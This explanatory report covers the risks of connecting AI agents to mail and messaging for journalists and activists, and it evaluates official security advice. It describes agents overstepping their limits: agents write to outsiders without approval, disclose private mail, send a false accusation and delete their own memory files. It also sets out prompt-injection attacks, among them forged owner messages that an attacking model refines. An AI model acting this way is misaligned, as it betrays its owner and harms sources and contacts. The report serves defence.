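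They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. According to this theory, whether it's appropriate to pass on information depends on the setting's norms about who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may be shared. An attacker can lie about any of these, for example by faking the sender or inventing a permission, so that the action would be appropriate if the claim were true.

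The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one with a genuine request and one with a request that an attacker has invented. Because the agent sees the same evidence in both, it acts with the same probability, *q*, in both. It therefore refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *q* and obeys the false one with probability *q*. These two error rates add up to one, so training can lower one only by raising the other.

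Researchers tested how easily an attacker can construct such a situation. They gave an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a tool for sending mail, but permission only to read and summarise. Ordinary emails that claimed authority made it send a message 0.67% of the time. When a second instance of the same model repeatedly rewrote the emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, at least one attempt succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by inventing an earlier message from the owner. The best of these emails also worked on other models, from 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacking instance had read the assistant's standing instructions, which an outsider usually can't see. The researchers also counted any sent email as a success, whether or not it contained secrets, and all the models they tested now have successors.

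The best reply is that the proof applies only when the agent can't tell the two situations apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that such a pair always exists. The agent can use a cryptographic signature to verify who sent a message, check a claim against the company's records, or ask its owner. A human secretary with only the email to go on would be equally stuck, so the result is really about acting on unchecked claims. People handle that problem by telephoning someone when the stakes are high.

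Clear limits also help. In 100 scenarios with no attacker, a colleague's email combined a permitted task with a request to write to an outsider, which the owner hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of the scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Neither did once the owner had said that outside messages needed approval. The rate for GPT-5.2, an older model, fell from 65% to 12%. An attacker might still get around such an instruction, but vague delegation evidently causes problems even without an attacker.

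The paper's title is therefore defensible if "always" means that some deception will work on an agent that acts alone on unverified claims. That doesn't mean every agent is equally easy to deceive or that a deceived agent must do serious harm. As a deliberate trade-off, Lockdown Mode blocks genuine requests along with false ones, so the owner goes without whatever the genuine requests would have provided.

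### Keeping agents off sensitive devices

Many journalists and activists use the encrypted app Signal. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, set out the case against agents at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025. She gave the example of an agent that finds a concert, books tickets and tells the owner's friends. It would need access to the owner's browser, payment card, calendar and messages, and near-administrator control of the device. Until now, the operating system has kept each app's data largely separate. An agent that works across all the apps removes much of that separation.

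End-to-end encryption doesn't solve this. It keeps messages unreadable in transit, even to Signal, but an agent has to read a message to summarise it, so it must get the text after the phone has decrypted it. Pegasus does the same, but without the owner's consent. If the model runs on a company's servers, the text then goes to that company. The encryption between the two phones is still intact, but the company now has a readable copy that a hacker might steal or a court might order it to hand over.

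The other people in the conversation never agreed to the agent's access. A source who chose Signal because it keeps no readable copies may not know that the reporter's agent makes one. An agent can also misread a stranger's message or follow instructions in it, which gives outsiders a way into a conversation that encryption had closed to them.

Signal has already had to defend itself against software on its users' own computers. Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the screen so that users can search them later, could capture messages from Signal's desktop app. In May 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default. It used a mechanism meant to protect copyrighted video, because Microsoft had given app developers no better option. App developers have limited means of protecting messages when the operating system, or an agent with similar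 powers, reads the screen.

The safer choice for a person at high risk is not to install an agent on any device that holds conversations that could endanger someone. This protection doesn't depend on a setting working correctly or a model recognising an attack. Running the model on the phone would avoid sending text to a company, but the agent would still read hostile messages alongside private ones.

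The argument is weaker for ordinary email, which usually isn't end-to-end encrypted, so providers such as Google can already read it. Connecting an agent to a Gmail account still increases the risk. Refusing an agent also protects only one end of a conversation. A reporter who uses none can still have messages exposed through a source's agent, so everyone in a sensitive conversation would have to agree not to use one.

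### A restricted agent

A practical argument for restricting agents rather than avoiding them is that most people who are told to give up a useful tool will look for a way to keep using it. An employee who quietly connects a work mailbox to an unapproved agent is worse off than one who uses a limited, approved agent. OpenAI's approach is to remove ways for data to get out, while others advise giving an agent only read access.

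Limiting an agent to read access rules out some of the worst outcomes. An agent that can't send or post can't spread a false accusation to the owner's contacts or move a share price with an invented announcement. It can still search ten years of correspondence for a contract, or draft a reply for the owner to read and copy into an email. But it might leak what it reads through a web request, so it needs the network restrictions too. Together, the two limits deal with both theft and impersonation. The main remaining risk is a misleading summary, which a careful owner can check against the original.

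OpenAI's setting comes close to this combination only in a managed workspace, where an administrator can let the assistant read through a trusted mail app but not make changes. On a personal account, Lockdown Mode turns off Agent Mode and blocks conflicting live connections, leaving something close to a chatbot with uploaded files. For a freelance reporter, using Lockdown Mode is therefore not far from Whittaker's position. The reporter can still upload a leaked report and ask questions about it, if they are willing to give OpenAI a copy.

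ChatGPT lets personal users turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat, which is useful when a task needs the live web. But someone in a hurry can also turn it off because they read in a persuasive document that the task requires doing so. Assigning the restriction through a workplace role prevents this, but users then have to argue with the administrator whenever it blocks their work.

### Agents for activists with few resources

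Both positions treat the agent mainly as a danger. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Alex Gladstein (2026) thinks this overlooks what activists lose without one. Gladstein works at the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which supports dissidents, and he accepts that dictators will keep using AI for surveillance. But governments already have analysts, programmers and translators, and a small exile group usually doesn't. An assistant that does some of these jobs could therefore be worth more to the group than to the state it opposes.

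Gladstein regards OpenClaw's sudden popularity in late January 2026 as the turning point. Earlier tools could answer questions or build a website within a company's limits. OpenClaw lets activists choose the model, keep the agent's memory themselves and move it elsewhere. He says dissidents can now do planning, research and building in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, and for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000. HRF has since set up an "Agent Camp" to train human rights defenders in person. At the Oslo Freedom Forum in June, it gave leading dissidents several hours with its machines.

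Activists also have a security reason to control the technology they use. A company that provides their AI service can close their accounts and see what they ask. By May, some models could run entirely on an iPhone, which Gladstein sees as a sign that activists may eventually avoid both problems.

His figures on time and cost are unmeasured claims from an organisation that promotes these tools, and he admits that the first agents were buggy. More importantly, owning the agent doesn't make it harder to deceive. The agents that disclosed private mail in *Agents of Chaos* also ran on OpenClaw, and the researchers who had set them up controlled them. Groups with no security staff benefit most from an agent's work, but they are also the least able to notice when it has gone wrong.

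Still, much of what Gladstein describes needs no access to anyone's secrets. An agent can build a campaign's website, research a law or prepare a survey on a separate computer, with its own accounts and no connection to members' mail or chats. An activist who works this way could keep most of the savings while following Whittaker's advice on the phone that holds the group's conversations. But Gladstein also lists contacting people on the owner's behalf, which requires the agent to know who those people are, and in some movements the police want those names more than anything else.

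## Which protections for people at high risk still apply

Security agencies were advising people at high risk long before anyone could connect an AI agent to a mailbox. Most of their advice aims to keep attackers out of accounts and phones. An agent already has its owner's permission to use the account, so some of these protections no longer work as they used to.

Britain's NCSC gives its advice in a leaflet, *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024), and in an alert about messaging apps, published in Wired-Gov's *NCSC warns of messaging app targeting* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) for people in senior government and political positions. CISA (2024) and nine other agencies also wrote a guide for civil society, including journalists, dissidents and diaspora groups.

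The table tests the main items of advice against the recorded cases:

| Protection | What it stops | With an agent connected | Case that shows this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing-resistant login | False sign-in pages | Bypassed, because the agent is already logged in | Stolen Claude sessions |
| Phone lockdown setting and updates | Some spyware | Intact on the phone, but no help if the agent runs elsewhere | EchoLeak |
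| End-to-end encryption | Interception in transit | Bypassed if the agent can read the chat | Pegasus, which also reads decrypted messages |
| Disappearing messages | Theft of old messages | Weakened if the agent keeps notes | False memories that outlasted the emails that planted them |
| Separate accounts and devices | One break-in leading to another | Intact unless one agent or account connects them | The Dispatch flaw in Claude |
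| Smaller public footprint | Research on the person | Weakened, because a mailbox reveals more | Ash's list of 124 emails |
| Confirming by a second channel | Impersonation | Intact if a person checks, bypassed if the agent acts alone | Pinchy and "Dan" |
| Reviewing connected apps and linked devices | Access that an attacker has added | Intact, but can't reveal misuse of an approved agent | Misuse of stolen AI keys |
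| Threat notifications and expert help | Attacks the target can't see | Intact for phones and mailboxes, unproven for agents | The Serbian student; EchoLeak |

### Logging in

A phishing-resistant login would have stopped Star Blizzard's fake sign-in pages, because a security key or passkey works only on the genuine site. CISA recommends using one for every valuable account and then turning off weaker methods, which an attacker could otherwise use. The NCSC leaflet recommends an authenticator app instead. CISA considers these apps better than text message codes but still vulnerable to phishing, so people at high risk should follow CISA's advice. A later NCSC alert does recommend passkeys for WhatsApp and Signal.

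CISA also recommends setting a PIN with the mobile phone company, which makes it harder for someone else to take over the number, as attackers did with the number linked to the SEC's X account. Using an agent doesn't change how well the PIN works.

A security key does not protect against a stolen session or a deceptive email that an authorised agent reads. By itself, it would not have helped Keir Giles, since he was using Google's genuine site. Citizen Lab recommends that people at greater risk enrol in Google's Advanced Protection Program, a stricter set of protections for Google accounts, and thinks it would help block attacks like the one on Giles.

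The assistant's account and the mailbox linked to it should both have a phishing-resistant login where the service offers one. Pentera demonstrated that someone who gets into the mailbox may be able to get into the assistant too.

### Phones, encryption and deleted messages

Apple's Lockdown Mode limits apps, websites and phone features to give spyware less to attack. CISA and the NCSC recommend it, along with prompt updates. Unlike updates, Lockdown Mode can also help against flaws Apple doesn't know about, because an attacker can't exploit a feature that is off. It can't protect the features that remain on. CISA's guide for civil society adds that restarting a phone weekly may remove some spyware. But someone with a working zero-click attack could presumably infect the phone again.

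Using an agent doesn't undo these protections, but they may not cover the agent itself. EchoLeak took data from Microsoft's servers, so the security of the victim's phone made no difference. People who run their own agent also have to keep it updated. Microsoft fixed Copilot for everyone at once, but OpenClaw's fix for instructions hidden in shared contacts protects only those who install it.

Encryption still works well, although attackers have repeatedly got around it. In *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), the FBI and CISA reported that Russian intelligence services had gained access to thousands of accounts without breaking any app's encryption. They particularly targeted Signal users, including current and former US officials, politicians and journalists. The attackers posed as the app's support service and persuaded people to link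 the attackers' device to their account or hand over login codes. They could then read the victims' messages and see and message their contacts. People who connect an AI agent to a chat app may voluntarily give it much the same ability to read and send messages, which is why Signal's president objects to such agents.

Disappearing messages reduce what an intruder can find, as long as no copies remain elsewhere. By June 2026 the Russian attackers were also asking for the keys to people's message backups, according to FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026). A stolen key still works even if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number. Generating a new key prevents future downloads with the old one, but the attacker keeps any backup already downloaded.

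An agent's persistent memory can become another copy of a disappearing message. An accurate note about a source's message could last as long as the false notes that Zhang and colleagues planted, whatever timer the source had set in the chat app. Anyone who relies on disappearing messages has to keep the agent out of those chats or delete what it saved. The NCSC and the FBI both point out that officials may have to keep some messages by law.

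### Separate accounts and a smaller public footprint

The NCSC advises people to do their work on accounts and devices that their employer manages. Attackers target people in their private lives as well as at work, and New Zealand's NCSC warns that they take the easiest route. Star Blizzard, for example, prefers to target personal email addresses.

Keeping work and personal mailboxes separate offers much less protection if one agent is connected to both, because an email sent to one might lead the agent to search the other. Using the same assistant account on several computers creates a similar problem, as the Dispatch flaw showed, so a separate work laptop protects its owner better if the personal assistant isn't signed in there.

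Official advice also recommends putting less personal information online. CISA suggests asking friends and family to share less too, but recognises that people in civil society often need a public profile for their work. Shortening a long profile may do little against AI-written phishing, since the people with the longest profiles clicked least on the personalised emails in Czybik and colleagues' test. Removing a home address or a list of relatives would still be sensible, because an agency compiling a file on someone would want those details.

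None of this protects information that an agent reveals from private mail, such as the list of senders and subjects that Ash disclosed.

### Confirming requests and checking connections

Citizen Lab advises people to verify a correspondent through another channel, such as a call to their workplace, before sharing account information or changing a setting. The FBI and CISA give similar advice about unexpected chat messages. This check is among the most useful precautions in these documents because it works whether a message comes from a stranger, an AI or a friend's stolen account.

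An agent can undermine this check by acting before anyone makes it, as Pinchy did when it answered "Dan". For sensitive requests, a person should make the call, and software should hold the agent's action until they have. Contacts who want to check a strange email also need to be able to reach the owner through a channel the agent can't answer, such as the telephone.

Regularly reviewing what is connected to an account can reveal access that an attacker has added. In *CISA warns of attacks targeting Signal and WhatsApp users*, Freedom of the Press Foundation describes misuse of Signal's linked devices as one of the most common attacks of this kind. The NCSC recommends regularly checking linked devices and the members of group chats. The equivalents in a mailbox are connected apps and app-specific passwords.

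The owner has to know what should be on the list. Giles's attacker had him give a password an official-looking label, so he might have recognised the entry as his own and left it there. Citizen Lab suggests that providers regularly remind people which of these passwords exist. An agent also appears as something the owner approved, and the list doesn't show whether a stranger has misused it. Reviewing the list is still worthwhile because it lets owners disconnect agents they no longer use.

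### Warnings and expert help

A warning can reveal an attack that its target would probably never notice, as Apple's did for the Serbian student. In Britain, people at higher risk can register their personal accounts with the NCSC, which can then alert them to malicious activity, SC Media UK reported. A second service, for political candidates and election officials, warns them when they try to visit a site the NCSC knows is malicious and blocks their devices from sending data there. This service may not help with an agent that runs on a company's servers, like the one in ShadowLeak.

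CISA refers people in civil society to Access Now's Digital Security Helpline and Amnesty International's Security Lab, which both offer hands-on support to anyone who believes they are the subject of a targeted attack. Executives would normally turn to their employer's security team or a private company instead.

It is less clear who would warn someone about an attack on their agent. Anthropic notified users after thieves stole their Claude sessions, but that warning concerned common malware, not an attack on one chosen person. The published cases don't show whether any AI company would warn a customer if a government tried to steer their agent. A helpline would also need the vendor's records to investigate such an attack.

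### Official guidance on agents

The NCSC's leaflet and messaging alert don't mention agents, and neither do CISA's two guides. The omission is understandable in the documents from 2024, but less so in the alert, which is from April 2026. CISA revised its mobile guidance in November 2025. *CISA’s Fresh Mobile Security Playbook*, a summary of the revision by the company Captain Compliance, covers linked devices, group chats and automatic deletion, but not agents.

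Most guidance that covers agents is for organisations. In May 2026 Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, published the most detailed example with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad access to sensitive data. By that standard, an agent shouldn't read a reporter's mail from confidential sources. In August the British NCSC published interim advice for firms, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance is still to come. The NCSC warned firms not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, which can fail or be too weak for risky uses.

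The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises people who connect an assistant to their own mail, calendar or files. It recommends read-only access where possible and explicit approval before the assistant sends an external email. But its advice is for the general public. Because guidance on agents doesn't cover targeted attacks on individuals, a dissident who wants to use an agent has to combine it with separate guidance on those attacks, which doesn't cover agents.

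### Fewer rights and a separate account for the agent

The simplest protection is to withhold access, because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. *Agents of Chaos* describes an accidental example, in which the agent Ash emailed a false accusation and would also have posted it on Moltbook if its account hadn't been suspended. Read-only access prevents an agent from sending false messages or publishing false posts, but EchoLeak showed that preventing data theft also requires limits on the agent's network connections, such as those in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode.

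ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that every agent have its own identity. An individual can do this simply by giving the agent a separate email address and forwarding only the messages it needs. A stranger who deceives the agent can then reach those messages but not the rest of the owner's mailbox. The owner can also close the agent's account without losing their own.

The evidence for this arrangement is only suggestive. Jarvis had access to its owner's whole mailbox and disclosed financial and medical details from it, while Ash sent its false accusation from its own address rather than its owner's. These are single examples from a study that wasn't designed to compare the two arrangements. A separate address also can't protect a secret that the owner forwards by mistake.

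### Whether people read what they approve

Many safeguards depend on a person approving the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, which gives reason to doubt how well these safeguards work. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

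Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research company. Partway through each session, it changed one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

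Anthropic was evaluating a feature that it wanted to make the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, so their own projects were not at risk. Someone about to write to a confidential source would probably be more careful. Still, the drop during longer sessions should concern anyone who plans to approve every step an agent takes.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied tasks closer to those of a personal agent. The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, and a second left the decisions to a model. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private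 information.

The group that set its own rules did worst, stopping about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with roughly 60% for the people who approved each action and 54% for the model. The 20-point gap between the two groups of people has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points, so a gap in this direction would be surprising if the rules worked better. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

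People did much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, probably in part because the tasks differed. A request to send a file is easier to understand than a computer command. Unrequested actions also made up more than a third of the simulated day, so participants had frequent reminders to be careful, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. In a real mailbox, the actions to approve would be easy to understand, as in Yan's study, but attacks would be rare, as in Anthropic's.

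Both studies support asking people for fewer decisions. If the owner doesn't need the assistant to take a certain action, blocking it is safer than requiring approval, because a block doesn't depend on the owner paying attention later. Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users had chosen because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it evaluated often offered only one alternative to repeated prompts, an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over.

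Even a careful person may lack the information needed to judge an action because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains, that information may not be in the action itself. In the invoice fraud that Sublime Security found, forwarding a document to a colleague would look harmless unless the approver knew that a stranger's hidden text had requested it. The same paper cites work by Wang showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software carries out. People also approach delegated work differently from unexpected mail. According to *Are You Sure?* (2026), they tend to ask whether a task is done rather than whether it is safe.

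A useful approval prompt for an email would show the full recipient address, the exact text and the message that led to it. The software should then send only that text to that address. People may read proposals of this kind more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it looks dangerous.

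Owners should also check that their agent still asks for approval before it acts, especially if they expect to see each email before it is sent. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This may well be safer for people who approve every request, but Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

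### Activity logs

A log can help an owner work out whom to warn, though it can't recall a message the agent has sent. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends recording an agent's instructions, its tool use, the data it accessed and the approvals it received. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that agents shouldn't be able to write to their own logs. Ash's behaviour supports this advice, because it deleted its memory and instruction files when the false owner asked.

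A complete log may be too long to be useful. The five countries' agencies warn that an agent's records are often repetitive and loosely structured. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. It recommends that companies highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent accessed. For a mailbox, a short weekly list of new recipients and unusual searches would probably help more than a full log.

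Even a good list can miss an attack that looks like normal work, as the misuse of stolen AI keys did. Logs are most useful when the agent is also tightly limited, because if it never writes to strangers, a single message to one is easy to notice.

### A journalist's three accounts

Consider a freelance reporter who investigates local corruption and wants an agent to save her some time. She has a mailbox for confidential sources, another for routine work, and a public social media account. She might grant these rights:

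| Account | Read | Send | Post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source mail | None | None | Not applicable |
| Routine mail | Only messages she forwards | None; the agent writes drafts | Not applicable |
| Public account | Published posts only | None | None; the agent writes drafts |

The journalist should decide how to handle her email with sources first, because a mistake there could lead to someone else losing a job or their freedom. Approval prompts wouldn't protect her sources' names, since the agent would have read them before it proposed an action. Her sources also haven't agreed to let an agent read their messages. She keeps this mailbox on a separate device without an assistant, protects it with a security key, and doesn't paste interview transcripts into a chatbot. This means she can't have an agent search years of correspondence, which could be a real drawback during a long investigation.

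Routine mail includes press releases, invoices and requests for interviews. A new source may well write first to whichever address is public, so she doesn't connect the whole mailbox, though that would save the most time. Instead, she gives the agent its own address and forwards only messages she has looked at. It can summarise them and draft replies, which she copies into her own mail program and sends herself. She also turns off the agent's web access for this work and calls the sender before acting on any change to payment details. Forwarding messages one by one takes effort, so she might reasonably handle short ones without the agent.

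The public account contains few secrets outside its private messages, where strangers may offer tips, so the agent doesn't get access to those messages. It can draft posts from her published articles, but she publishes the posts herself because a false statement in her name could damage her reputation before she noticed it. If she wants a post to appear overnight, she can schedule the finished text on the platform instead of giving the agent permission to post.

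She needs to revise these choices as her work changes. If a press officer who has been a routine contact offers her a confidential document, she should immediately move that conversation to the source account. She should also delete the earlier messages from the agent's mailbox and check the agent's memory and past chats for the press officer's name.
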